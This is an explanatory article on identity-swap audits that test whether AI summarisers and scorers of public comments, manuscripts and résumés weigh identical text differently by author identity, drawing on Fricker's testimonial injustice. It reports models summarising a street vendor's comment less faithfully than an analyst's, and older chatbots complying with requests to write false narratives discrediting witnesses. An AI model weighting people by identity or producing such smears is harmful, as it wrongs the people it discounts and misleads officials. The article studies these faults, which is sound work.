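# Identity-swap audits of how AI systems weigh people's testimony

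## Credibility weights and testimonial injustice in systems that combine views

An identity-swap audit tests whether an AI system treats the same words differently depending on who appears to have written them. The tester keeps a text fixed, changes the name, job title or other cue that identifies its author, and compares the outputs. The audits examine aggregation systems, which score, rank, summarise or combine contributions from many people into an output that others rely on. Examples include a program that condenses thousands of letters to a government agency into a short briefing and a model that scores manuscripts for a journal's editors. A contribution's credibility weight is how much it counts in the output. The moral concern behind the audits comes from philosophy, where Miranda Fricker in 2007 gave the name testimonial injustice to cases in which a speaker gets less credibility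 than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity.

### Systems in use in late 2026

US federal agencies provide the best-documented examples. An agency that wants to issue a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and respond to the significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They note that at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments. Comments can change the law. Using a language model to label matched passages, Spangher and colleagues estimated that agencies took wording directly from about 11 percent of the comments matched to provisions they modified and 26 percent of those matched to provisions they added.

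The tools differ in how much they decide. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg Environment report from August, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative model to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation's plans describe AI agents that sort comments and detect their sentiment. The CDC project dates to July 2023. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an inventory entry from the CDC's parent department, explains that the project uses a generative model because a classifier trained on the arguments about one rule may not work for the next.

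Federal agencies' use of AI to handle public comments is still unsettled. On October 26, 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure, asked the public how agencies handle comments. Its study will cover "algorithmic tools", according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. National Law Review also reports that a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency has a pilot that summarises comments and drafts responses, and that the agency has listed another tool, not yet deployed at the time, for picking out "substantive material". HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* lists as retired a language model that tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent and wrote first drafts of summaries.

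Outside government, the online deliberation platform Pol.is already clusters participants' opinions in real time, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position*. They favour AI assistance in public deliberation but warn that summaries written by language models often under-represent minority viewpoints.

A tool can respond to identity only if some sign of identity reaches it. In slides on AI and public comments, Erickson (2026) lists extracting names, email addresses and organisations among the functions of comment processing, along with identifying commenter type and detecting stance. A research prompt in *When Models Disagree* (2026) instructs a model to identify a comment's stance and type of submitter in the same pass, and to check the organisation field first. In the CDC entry, HHS answers "No" when asked whether the tool involves personally identifiable information that the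 agency maintains, but signs of identity may still reach the tool because people sign their letters and mention their jobs in the text.

### Explicit and implicit weights

Some systems set a credibility weight as a number. Suppose eleven people comment on a proposal and six of them favour it. Let s be 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent, and let w be the weight of each person's view. Then

support = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₁s₁₁) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₁).

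With equal weights, support is 6 out of 11, or 55 percent. If the system counts each of the six supporters at 0.8, support falls to 4.8 out of 9.8, or 49 percent. The supporters lose their majority even though nobody changed their mind and every comment was included. This happens at any weight below five sixths, about 0.83.

The result depends on whom the discount hits.

| Weights | Support | Share |
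|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 6 / 11 | 55% |
| All six supporters at 0.8 | 4.8 / 9.8 | 49% |
| Three of the six supporters at 0.8 | 5.4 / 10.4 | 52% |
| Everyone at 0.8 | 4.8 / 8.8 | 55% |
| All five opponents at 1.25 | 6 / 12.25 | 49% |

Discounting the testimony of one social group changes the total only to the extent that its members lean one way on the question. Whether the discount changes the majority also depends on how evenly opinion is split. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, used a language model to record the position of each of roughly 51,000 comments on a White House proposal about federal grants, and found about 94 percent opposed and 6 percent in favour. To erase that majority, a system would have to give each opponent less than about 0.064 of the weight it gives each supporter.

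Explicit weights can be unrelated to identity. Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments and extract claims from a representative of each group, so a form letter with ten thousand signatories enters the analysis about as often as a letter with one. Each copy therefore gets a very small weight, for a reason that anyone can state and dispute. A weight can also be zero. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that officials could have a tool discard every comment that mentions race or gender, though he gives no example of an agency doing this to comments.

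Headcounts are a poor model of how an agency is supposed to decide. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs rulemaking, does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments; the emphasis is on the substance of distinct arguments. A single letter with a good argument may properly outweigh a thousand without one. Most of the weighing therefore happens without numbers to inspect, through what a summary includes or omits and how much space it gives each point.

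A contribution's implicit weight can still be defined as how much the output would change without it. If a model is summarizing the same eleven comments in one page, deleting one opponent's letter might remove a paragraph on compliance costs, while deleting one supporter's letter might change nothing. By this measure, the opponent's letter had a large weight and the supporter's had almost none, even if the instructions told the model to treat everyone equally.

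The measure can mislead when two supporters make the same point. Removing either one leaves the summary unchanged, so both appear to have no influence. The tester has to remove both to see that the point had an influence. Language models' output also varies from run to run, so summaries will differ somewhat even when the tester removes nobody.

It is also impossible to tell from a low implicit weight alone what caused it. When Spangher and colleagues asked models for feedback on proposed rules, most models' feedback overlapped most with the claims of government commenters (up to 68 percent) and least with those of labour unions (as low as 26 percent). A summariser with the same leaning might give a union's letter little weight because of its argument, regardless of who signed it. Deleting letters cannot show whether the argument or the signature caused the low weight. Changing the signature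 while keeping the argument the same comes closer, which is why the audits swap identities.

### Fricker on deficits, Medina on excess

Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing* defines an epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. Testimonial injustice is one of its two main forms. As Gonzales Rose (2024) breaks down Fricker's definition in *A Critical Perspective on Testimonial Injustice*, there must be a wrong against a speaker, due to negative identity prejudice, that results in an unfair credibility deficit. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when their testimony is given less weight than their evidence and reliability warrant. Fricker's central example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of raping a white woman, truthfully denies it, and the jury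 disbelieves him because he is Black.

Fricker counts a credibility deficit as testimonial injustice only when it arises from prejudice, and puts other deficits down to bad luck. *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial* quotes a passage from her book that describes prejudices as judgements, favourable or unfavourable, that show some resistance to counter-evidence because of the holder's "affective investment". A hearer who is merely mistaken lacks that investment. For example, the television detective Lieutenant Columbo pretends to be a bumbler so that suspects will underestimate him. He suffers a credibility deficit as a result, but his manner gives the suspects good evidence for their low opinion.

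Innocent errors are easy to make when processing comments. Only about 71 percent of the comments that Spangher and colleagues gathered came through their pipeline in usable form, partly because the software failed on some PDF files. A scientist whose letter was in one of those files had a weight of zero in the later analysis, even though nobody was prejudiced against her.

Prejudice can also give a speaker a credibility excess, which is more weight than the speaker's evidence and reliability warrant. Fricker accepts this, but Gonzales Rose reports that Fricker discusses few significant harms that result. This is because Fricker defines the injustice as a wrong done to the speaker, and someone who is believed too readily has usually not been slighted as a knower. However, the philosopher Emmalon Davis, whom Gonzales Rose cites, argues that even a flattering stereotype can harm the person it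 flatters, for instance by leaving her without a proper hearing on subjects outside the stereotype.

In a 2011 paper, José Medina criticized Fricker for looking at one speaker at a time. He argues that credibility is "a comparative and contrastive quality", so trusting one person more than they deserve means trusting others comparatively less. He objects to trust that is out of proportion to what speakers deserve, but does not claim that there is a fixed stock of credibility to share out. In *To Kill a Mockingbird*, the jurors disbelieve Tom Robinson partly because they over-believe his accuser, Mayella Ewell, and Medina holds that the two errors support each other. Gonzales Rose makes a similar argument about criminal trials generally, where jurors often have to choose between two accounts and giving a prosecution witness undeserved credibility harms the defendant.

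Medina's point follows from arithmetic when a system takes a weighted average. Only the ratio between the weights affects the result, so counting the five opponents at 1.25 gives the supporters the same 49 percent share as counting the six supporters at 0.8. The supporters lose their majority even though the system has marked none of them down. A ranking has a similar effect if officials read only the top of the list. Fricker's asymmetry applies better where a system scores each text on its own against a fixed standard, because a generous score for a professor then takes nothing directly from a student. With weighted averages and rankings, an audit that looked only for groups the system marks down would miss part of the harm.

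### Whether a model can commit testimonial injustice

Fricker wrote about people who listen to other people. If a language model has no beliefs or motives, it has no affective investment in anything and cannot be prejudiced in her sense. On a strict reading, a model that gave a comment half the space because a cleaner had signed it would impose a credibility deficit, possibly a large one, without committing a testimonial injustice.

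Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, keep the concept of testimonial injustice but locate the prejudice in the training data. Models learn from text in which people have already discredited certain groups, then reproduce the pattern and spread it widely. Kay and colleagues call the result "amplified" testimonial injustice and the model an "unwitting perpetrator". They also argue that, in the algorithmic setting, the credibility deficit does harm because people give the machine too much credibility and believe its account over that of the person it discredits. Fricker's cases do not need this condition.

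That condition fits comment summaries well, because an official who reads the summary instead of the letters has nothing else to go on. Ascher, in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), doubts that agencies can easily check such a summary, because the obvious check is to review the comment record again. He suggests tests that take less work, such as running a model on the comments from a past rulemaking and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis.

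Kay and colleagues rely on an early 2023 study in which NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives. The version built on GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of the prompts, and in a rerun, GPT-4 complied with all 100. One of the narratives was that grieving parents from the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. The study shows that those models, now long out of date, would produce text that discredits witnesses when asked. Unlike an identity swap, it does not show whether they gave different weight to identical statements from different people, which audits of comment summaries have since measured.

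*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) extends the term further, to the filters that remove text before training and the guardrails that block unsafe content in use. Llama-Guard, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 38.1 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept about nine in ten of the ones the systems flagged. But these sentences are about a group, and their writers may belong to any group, so the finding concerns which subjects get through moderation and gives little evidence about whom a system believes.

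A simpler approach is to drop the requirement of prejudice, as *Credibility Deficits, Memory Errors and the Criminal Trial* does in its argument about human jurors. Ordinary memory is prone to small errors, and jurors who catch a witness in a trivial one tend to discount everything else the witness has told them. This can happen to anyone, but it is especially likely to happen to people stereotyped as unreliable or untrustworthy, even when the juror bears them no ill will. The paper treats this as a separate harm that shares many features with Fricker's testimonial injustice, rather than widening her term to cover it. The argument is not about AI, but it carries over easily, because we can judge whether a system gives a group's testimony too little weight without good reason by looking at its outputs and the speakers, without a theory of machine minds.

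Blame, however, falls on people. A developer who has never tested a system may be making Fricker's innocent error. That is harder to say of an agency that learns its tool discounts certain commenters and keeps using it unchanged, because Fricker defines prejudice partly by its resistance to counter-evidence. Her definition also requires an affective investment, which would still need to be shown, since a tight budget or a deadline could equally explain the delay. Discussing how models misrepresent marginalised groups, Kay and colleagues suggest that the position of the people who build and oversee these systems may make them less likely to notice such failures, or to correct them when shown the evidence.

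## How an identity-swap audit works

Psychologists ran experiments that attributed identical texts to different sources decades before there were language models to test. Auditors now take most of their design from those experiments and a later one by two economists.

### Three experiments on people

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. They kept the text of each article fixed and varied the source named at the end. For the submarine article, they named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class considered trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1 percent considered trustworthy. Each article also had a version for and a version against, built from much the same facts,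 so that neither source was tied to one position.

Students moved toward the article's conclusion in a net 23.0 percent of cases when they trusted the source and 6.6 percent when they did not. They did about equally well on a quiz about the facts (84 against 81.5 percent correct), so they had learned about as much from the distrusted sources but discounted it. The gap varied widely by topic. It was 36 percentage points for submarines, but on cinemas a distrusted gossip columnist changed slightly more minds than Fortune magazine, so an experiment with only the cinema article would have given the opposite result.

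*Are women prejudiced against women?* (Goldberg, 1968) varied the author's sex. Forty female college students read six articles from professional journals. Half saw a given article under a man's name, such as John T. McKay, and half saw it under a woman's, such as Joan T. McKay. Each article had nine ratings, which gave 54 comparisons. Ratings were more favorable under the man's name in 44 comparisons and under the woman's in seven, with three ties.

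The 54 comparisons are far from independent, because they came from only six articles and the same forty readers. The differences were statistically significant in just three fields: law, city planning and linguistics. In art history the scores slightly favour the woman, although Goldberg writes that men did better in every field. Each field had only one article, so the law result might reflect the field or only that article. *Joan McKay Versus John McKay* (1989), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled the studies that had used Goldberg's design. The average difference between ratings of men and women was negligible, and the size of the effect varied from study to study.

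In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the experiment on real employers. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 fictitious résumés, half under white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh and half under Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the first group and 6.45 percent of the second. An employer who got the same résumé twice under different names would have recognized the experiment, so the researchers answered most advertisements with four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose which résumé in each pair carried the Black-sounding name. The two groups of résumés therefore match on average, but no employer judged the same résumé under both names.

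### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the idea behind these experiments a formal version. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every alternative value a′. Here Ŷ is the system's output, A is a protected attribute such as race, X is everything else observed about the person, and U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model causes. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value by intervention, as an experimenter would. For a person with attribute a and features x, the output must have the same probability distribution whether the attribute stays at a or changes to a′.

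To work this out, the analyst estimates the background factors from what is known about the person, sets the attribute to its new value, and recalculates everything that the attribute influences. Counterfactual fairness differs from an identity swap in the last step. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute. A person's schooling, experience and language may all depend on their social group, and so may the letter they write to an agency, so under the formal definition the letter can change too. An identity-swap audit keeps the letter and changes the signature, so it measures only how the system responds to the signature.

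Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Suppose members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge that group, even if it never asks about race. Writing a different race on the application wouldn't change the price, but the pricing would still be unfair by Kusner and colleagues' definition. Similarly, a summariser that discounts phrases common in one community could show zero swap effect when the tester changes only the name.

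The full definition is harder to apply because it needs a causal model of how identity shapes the rest of a person's life. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone using the definition must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. A swap avoids most of those choices, but it assumes that the tester can change a person's identity without changing anything else, an assumption disputed in a later section.

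### The swap effect and its baseline

Let w(t, a) be the weight that a system gives to text t when the text carries identity a. The weight might be a score, or a measure taken from a summary, such as how much of the text's meaning survives in it. The swap effect for that text is

w(t, a) − w(t, b),

and the audit's main result is the average of this difference over all the texts.

A positive average means that a does better than b. It leaves open whether the system favours a or marks down b. To find out, the tester also runs each text with no identity signal. Writing w(t, 0) for this no-identity baseline,

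w(t, a) − w(t, b) = [w(t, a) − w(t, 0)] + [w(t, 0) − w(t, b)].

The first bracket is a's gain over the baseline, and the second is b's loss. In an invented example, a model gives each of four texts a score out of 100.

| Text | Identity A | No identity | Identity B | Swap effect | A's gain | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 69 | 66 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 62 | 62 | 61 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
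| 3 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 55 | 55 | 54 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 67 | 66.25 | 64 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

A scores 3 points higher on average, and three quarters of that gap is B's loss.

Four texts are too few to trust this result, however. The four swap effects have a standard deviation of 2.45, so the standard error of their mean is 2.45 / √4, or about 1.22. With so few texts, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors to either side of the mean, from about −0.9 to 6.9. The interval includes zero, even though A scored higher than B on every text. If further texts had the same average and spread, a total of six would give an interval from 0.4 to 5.6, and a total of twenty would give one from 1.9 to 4.1.

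Using the same texts for both identities still makes the estimate much more precise. If the eight signed scores had come from eight different texts, the interval would run from about −14 to 20, because the texts differ from one another by far more than 3 points. Prasanna Tambe and his colleagues at Wharton had a similar problem when they audited hiring models. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, they first calculated adverse impact ratios, a standard measure that compares the rates at which groups are selected, but the results were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. They then changed only the names and pronouns in the same application materials, and could detect differences of a few percentage points across 11 models.

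An audit can measure the effect of swapping identities more reliably than it can split that effect into a gain for one identity and a loss for the other, because readers may fill in an identity that the tester has left out. *Goldberg Revisited* (Paludi and Bauer, 1983) repeated Goldberg's experiment with 360 students and added a third author name, "J. T. McKay". On a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, the article on politics averaged 2.1 when credited to John, 3.1 when credited to Joan and 2.6 when credited to J. T. The J. T. score was midway between the other two, but it wasn't a neutral baseline, because most readers had assumed J. T.'s sex. When asked, at least 90 percent of readers of each sex said they had taken the J. T. who wrote about politics for a man, and 85 percent had taken the J. T. who wrote about the psychology of women for a woman. Readers rated J. T. lower when they believed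 J. T. was female.

J. T. scored worse than John on politics even though nearly everyone thought J. T. was a man, so readers' guesses about the author's sex do not explain all the results. Paludi and Bauer conclude that readers treated J. T. more like Joan than like John, but their averages support this only for male readers. They suggest that people may associate initials with women.

With language models, the baseline result need not fall between the results for the two identities. In *FAIRE* (2025), an audit of résumé scoring, GPT-4o-mini scored human-resources résumés 0.52 points below the originals when they were marked as male and 0.34 below when they were marked as female. The female versions scored 0.18 points higher than the male ones, but both scored below the originals. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the other direction when the same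 model reviewed scientific manuscripts. Naming an author lowered the rate of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over all the invented authors, compared with blind review of the same manuscripts.

A tester can report the split as a description of what happens when a signal appears. The split does not show how much credibility either speaker deserves, because the system may treat the unsigned text too generously or too harshly. The comparison between a and b does not depend on that treatment, because w(t, 0) cancels out when the two brackets are added.

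### The protocol, step by step

Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) followed an unusually complete protocol in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, their audit of how eight models summarise public comments. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which leaves less room to pick an analysis because its result is striking.

The tester first chooses texts, which should resemble those the system will handle. Kim and colleagues downloaded 9,438 comments on two proposals, one from the Interior Department and one from the Environmental Protection Agency. They removed 6,923 near-duplicates, left out very short comments, and sampled the rest to include both long and short comments, some with much substance and some with little. This left 182 comments, fewer than the 200 they had planned. Howell and colleagues took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading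 journal. All ten had passed peer review, so the results may not carry over to borderline manuscripts, where a small change in the system's assessment matters most.

Next, the tester removes any identity signals already in the text, since a letter describing the writer's night shifts as a nurse would make little sense if it were signed by a financial analyst. Kim and colleagues used software to find such passages, one language model to rewrite them and another to check the result. They did not include either model in the later test. They planned to check 10 to 15 percent of the comments by hand, but the automated redaction needed so many corrections that they reviewed every comment.

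Deleting a name may not be enough to hide someone's identity. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, without internet access, could name who wrote six of the ten papers in their study. The journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but preprints and press coverage had already put the titles and names into that data. The researchers altered the titles and abstracts and retested until the model could no longer identify anyone.

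The auditor then adds the new signals, which should be crossed so that every value of one signal appears with every value of the others. Kim and colleagues used sixteen names, two for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and paired each name with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. This produced 32 signed versions of every comment, plus one unsigned. Because each name, such as Mary Miller, appears with both jobs, auditors can separate the effect of the job from the effect of the name. No later analysis could have separated them if only the Black-sounding names had been vendors. A later section discusses which signals to choose.

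The tester should run the versions in random order, because data collection can take weeks and a provider may change its service during that time. If the tester ran all the analyst versions first and all the vendor versions afterwards, such a change would look like an effect of occupation. Kim and colleagues drew a new random order for each combination of comment and model.

Auditors should also run some versions through the system more than once, because the output can change between runs. Kim and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero, then ran 20 of the comments five times each. They measured the consistency of the results with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation reflects lasting differences between items and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. Three of their four measures had correlations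 between 0.83 and 0.89. The fourth, the emotional tone of the summary, reached 0.695, just below their minimum of 0.70.

Repeating runs makes each score more exact but adds no new texts. Suppose the tester ran each of the four texts in the table fifty times and got the same scores every time. Treating the 200 resulting differences as independent would shrink the interval to between 2.7 and 3.3, and the result would look conclusive even though it still rested on four texts. Analysts avoid this error by modelling texts and names as random effects, meaning samples from the larger populations they want to draw conclusions about.

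Kim and colleagues gave each comment, each model and each name its own intercept. This allows any signature to affect the results for some comments more than others. It does not allow the effect of occupation to vary between comments, as the swap effects in the table do, from 1 to 6. That requires a random slope, and without one the stated uncertainty can be too small. Howell and colleagues instead used fixed effects for manuscripts, which remove differences in quality between the papers. Their 402,500 responses concern only ten papers, so their estimates are very precise for those ten but much less so for scientific papers in general.

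An audit with several signals and several outcome measures runs many tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about one in twenty will look significant when there is no real effect. The Holm–Bonferroni correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest of m with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With four hypotheses the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Kim and colleagues tested each of their four hypotheses about identity on four outcome measures but entered only the smallest p-value for each, so they corrected for four tests after running sixteen. This is lenient, though their main result, with a p-value below 0.001, would remain significant after a correction for all sixteen.

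Finally, the tester needs a way to recognise that a signal has no effect. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough, because there may have been too few texts to detect one, as in the example above. Kim and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with the effect and a model without it. They took a factor of 3 or more as support for an effect and a factor of one third or less as evidence against it. The two methods can disagree, as in one comparison of summary length with a p-value of 0.008 and a Bayes factor of 0.16. With tens of thousands of summaries, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Kim and colleagues call this result inconclusive, although by their own thresholds it counts against an effect.

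A finding of no effect is also more informative when the audit could have detected a small effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that their audit had an 80 percent chance of detecting a tiny difference of 0.039 standard deviations.

### What a model permits that a human reader does not

Someone who has read an article under John's name cannot then read it afresh under Joan's, so Goldberg needed two groups of readers and had to assume they were equally strict. A language model can judge the same text again with no memory of the first time. Howell and colleagues paired every manuscript with each combination of 40 names and four universities, and submitted each version to the model 50 times for every question. Because the text and the evaluator both stay the same, differences in strictness between readers do not affect the comparison.

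Researchers auditing a model also don't need to disguise the study or worry about participants dropping out. Hovland and Weiss disguised their first questionnaire as a national opinion survey and presented the experiment as part of a guest lecture. Of the 223 students who supplied some data, only 61 attended all three sessions. Howell and colleagues got usable answers to all 402,500 of their requests.

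An identity-swap audit depends on the requests being separate. If a chat application stores earlier conversations, the first signature could influence the second judgement. Howell and colleagues avoided this by sending each request through OpenAI's programming interface with no history attached. They could not remove what the model had learned in training, so they had to disguise the papers.

Testing the same model repeatedly also has drawbacks. Fifty runs of one version of GPT-4o-mini test only a single evaluator, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan tested more than a thousand employers. A model may also become unavailable during a study. Google retired one of the models Kim and colleagues had registered while they were collecting data, so they had to substitute a newer one.

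### One text at a time or many in a batch

Kim and colleagues gave the models one comment per request, but acknowledge that agencies may process comments in batches. This matters because a comment sent alone always gets a summary, while a model processing a batch has to divide space among the comments or rank them.

Suppose an official reads only the two highest-scoring letters of the four in the table. Text 3 is read under either signature. So is text 1, because even its score of 66 under B's signature beats text 2's highest possible score, 62. The 4-point swap effect therefore doesn't change whether text 1 is read. Now suppose a fifth letter scores 68. Text 1 is then read if A signed it, with 70 points, but not if B did, with 66. An audit of single texts would find the same 4-point effect in both situations.

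A batch may also change the weights themselves. When a professor's letter and a cleaner's letter arrive in the same prompt, a model can compare them, which could widen or narrow the gap between their weights. Single-text audits cannot show which. The weight of a text then depends on the other texts and their signatures, so w(t, a) becomes w(t, a; S), where S is the set of those texts and signatures. If the weights are shares of a fixed total, such as the space on a page, giving one speaker more leaves less for the others, as in the weighted averages discussed earlier.

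In their résumé experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported average callback rates and also the results for each advertisement, where their applicants competed with one another and with any real ones. About 83 percent of employers called none of their applicants. Of the 220 that called at least one, 111 favoured the applicants with white-sounding names, 46 favoured those with Black-sounding names, and 63 treated the two groups equally. The average gap in callback rates was 3.2 percentage points, but the name made no visible difference in a large majority of cases and may have decided who got an interview in the rest.

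To audit a batch of texts, a tester can leave their wording unchanged, shuffle the signatures among them many times, and record which arguments reach the summary or the top of the ranking. The tester also has to shuffle the order of the texts, because a model may favour whichever comes first or last. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an audit by Rozado, covering 22 models and 70 professions, that tested for both positional and gender bias.

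Auditing letters in batches takes much more testing. Twenty letters with two possible signatures each can be signed in more than a million ways, so the tester can only try a sample. The tester also needs many batches, because each letter's weight depends on the others in its batch, so twenty letters in one batch are not twenty independent observations. The no-identity baseline is harder to define too. If the tester removes one signature, that letter stands out as the only anonymous one. If the tester removes them all, each letter is weighed against anonymous letters instead of signed ones.

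## Unequal summaries of identical public comments

In April 2026, Kim and colleagues published the fullest test of comment summaries so far. They tested models that agencies can buy on real letters to federal agencies, so their audit is closer to a working aggregation system than any other. They report that the models summarised the same comment slightly less faithfully when it was attributed to a street vendor than to a financial analyst. Whether this result shows that the models treated the vendor as less credible depends on what the faithfulness measure captures.

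### The experiment

The 182 comments came from two dockets, the files in which an agency collects everything people submit on a proposal. There were 102 comments on the Interior Department's rules for environmental reviews and 80 on the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to repeal greenhouse gas limits for fossil-fuel power plants. Of the writers, 143 opposed the proposal they addressed and 22 supported it.

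Kim and colleagues removed the writers' own signs of identity from each comment, then added an opening sentence such as "My name is Mary Miller, and I am a street vendor" and a closing "Sincerely, Mary Miller". In a pilot they had signalled status by putting "PhD" after the name, but a doctorate also implies expertise, so they switched to one high-prestige job and one low-prestige job, neither obviously connected to environmental rules.

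Each model then received the instruction "Summarize this public comment". The eight models were GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 from Meta. They produced over 106,000 summaries. The main comparison uses 46,528 of them. The rest come from unsigned baselines, repeat runs, tests of other prompts, and comments with added errors.

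Kim and colleagues scored the summaries in four ways. For semantic similarity, a separate program turns the summary and the comment into lists of numbers, u and v, which point in similar directions when the texts are about similar things. The score is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when the directions coincide. A second program rates the summary's sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The third measure divides the summary's word count by the comment's. The fourth is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs from the length of the sentences and the number of syllables per word.

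Similarity comes closest to a credibility weight, since it is meant to show how much of a comment remains in the summary. It is still a rough guide because it measures overlap in subject matter, so a summary that reversed the writer's conclusion could score well. The other three measures are harder to interpret as weights. For example, simpler language might help an official understand a vendor's point. Kim and colleagues had registered a higher reading level as the worse outcome, but reclassified it as "context-dependent" after seeing that vendors' summaries had lower reading levels.

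### What changed with the occupation

| Outcome | Vendor minus analyst | 95% interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | −0.010 | −0.011 to −0.009 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | +0.028 | 0.015 to 0.041 | −0.25 |
| Length ratio | −0.003 | −0.005 to −0.001 | 0.55 |
| Reading grade | −0.71 | −0.80 to −0.61 | 18.3 |

Kim and colleagues describe these differences as about 1 percent less similarity, a 3 percent shift in sentiment and a reading level 0.7 grades lower. The sentiment shift is 3 percent of one point on a scale two points wide. Most summaries score near one end or the other, so the shift is roughly equivalent to 14 in every thousand summaries flipping from clearly negative to clearly positive. Since most of the writers opposed the proposals, a more positive summary could make their opposition look milder. The difference in length is about one and a half words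 for a 500-word comment.

The similarity and reading-level effects appeared in both dockets and under two other prompts, which the researchers tried on 25 comments. The sentiment effect disappeared under one of those prompts, and the length effect disappeared under both. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow because the statistical model has no random slope for occupation. But the similarity estimate is almost 18 standard errors from zero, so a wider interval would probably still exclude zero.

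Averaged over the eight models, adding a name and a job lowered similarity by about 0.037 compared with the unsigned comment. Given the gap between the two occupations, that is a loss of roughly 0.032 for the analyst and 0.043 for the vendor. About three quarters of the vendor's loss therefore comes from having any identity attached, since the analyst's comment loses that much too.

### The comment with "no further substantive feedback"

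In the study's most striking example, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised an unsigned comment from the EPA docket in detail. When the same comment was signed by Mary Miller, street vendor, the summary reported that she had identified herself and her profession and that "No further substantive feedback was provided". Similarity fell by 0.71. Kim and colleagues say the model appeared to dismiss regulatory content because of who submitted it.

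The comment's text makes that reading doubtful. It opens with a page from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the summary of the unsigned version describes it as an EPA announcement about the risks of certain chemicals. A street vendor did not write that, so a model could reasonably conclude that she wrote only the words introducing her. If the file contained only the notice, the study's rules should have excluded it as copied text. The comparison is also with the unsigned version, so to attribute the difference to the vendor's occupation, a reader would need to see that the same model summarised the notice in full when Mary Miller was a financial analyst.

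The researchers' example of a median case is much milder. Similarity fell by 0.033 when an evangelical Christian's comment in favour of pollution limits was attributed to Blanca Rodriguez, a street vendor. Gemini 3 Flash's summary opens with her name and job, then sets out the religious argument much as the summary of the unsigned comment does.

### Words about the author in the summary

Both of these summaries contain the words "street vendor", which suggests a simpler cause for part of the effect. Mentioning the commenter's job adds words that are not part of the comment's argument. If "street vendor" is further in meaning from a letter about power plants than "financial analyst" is, the similarity score will be lower for the vendor's summary even when it keeps every argument. Kim and colleagues report no control for this.

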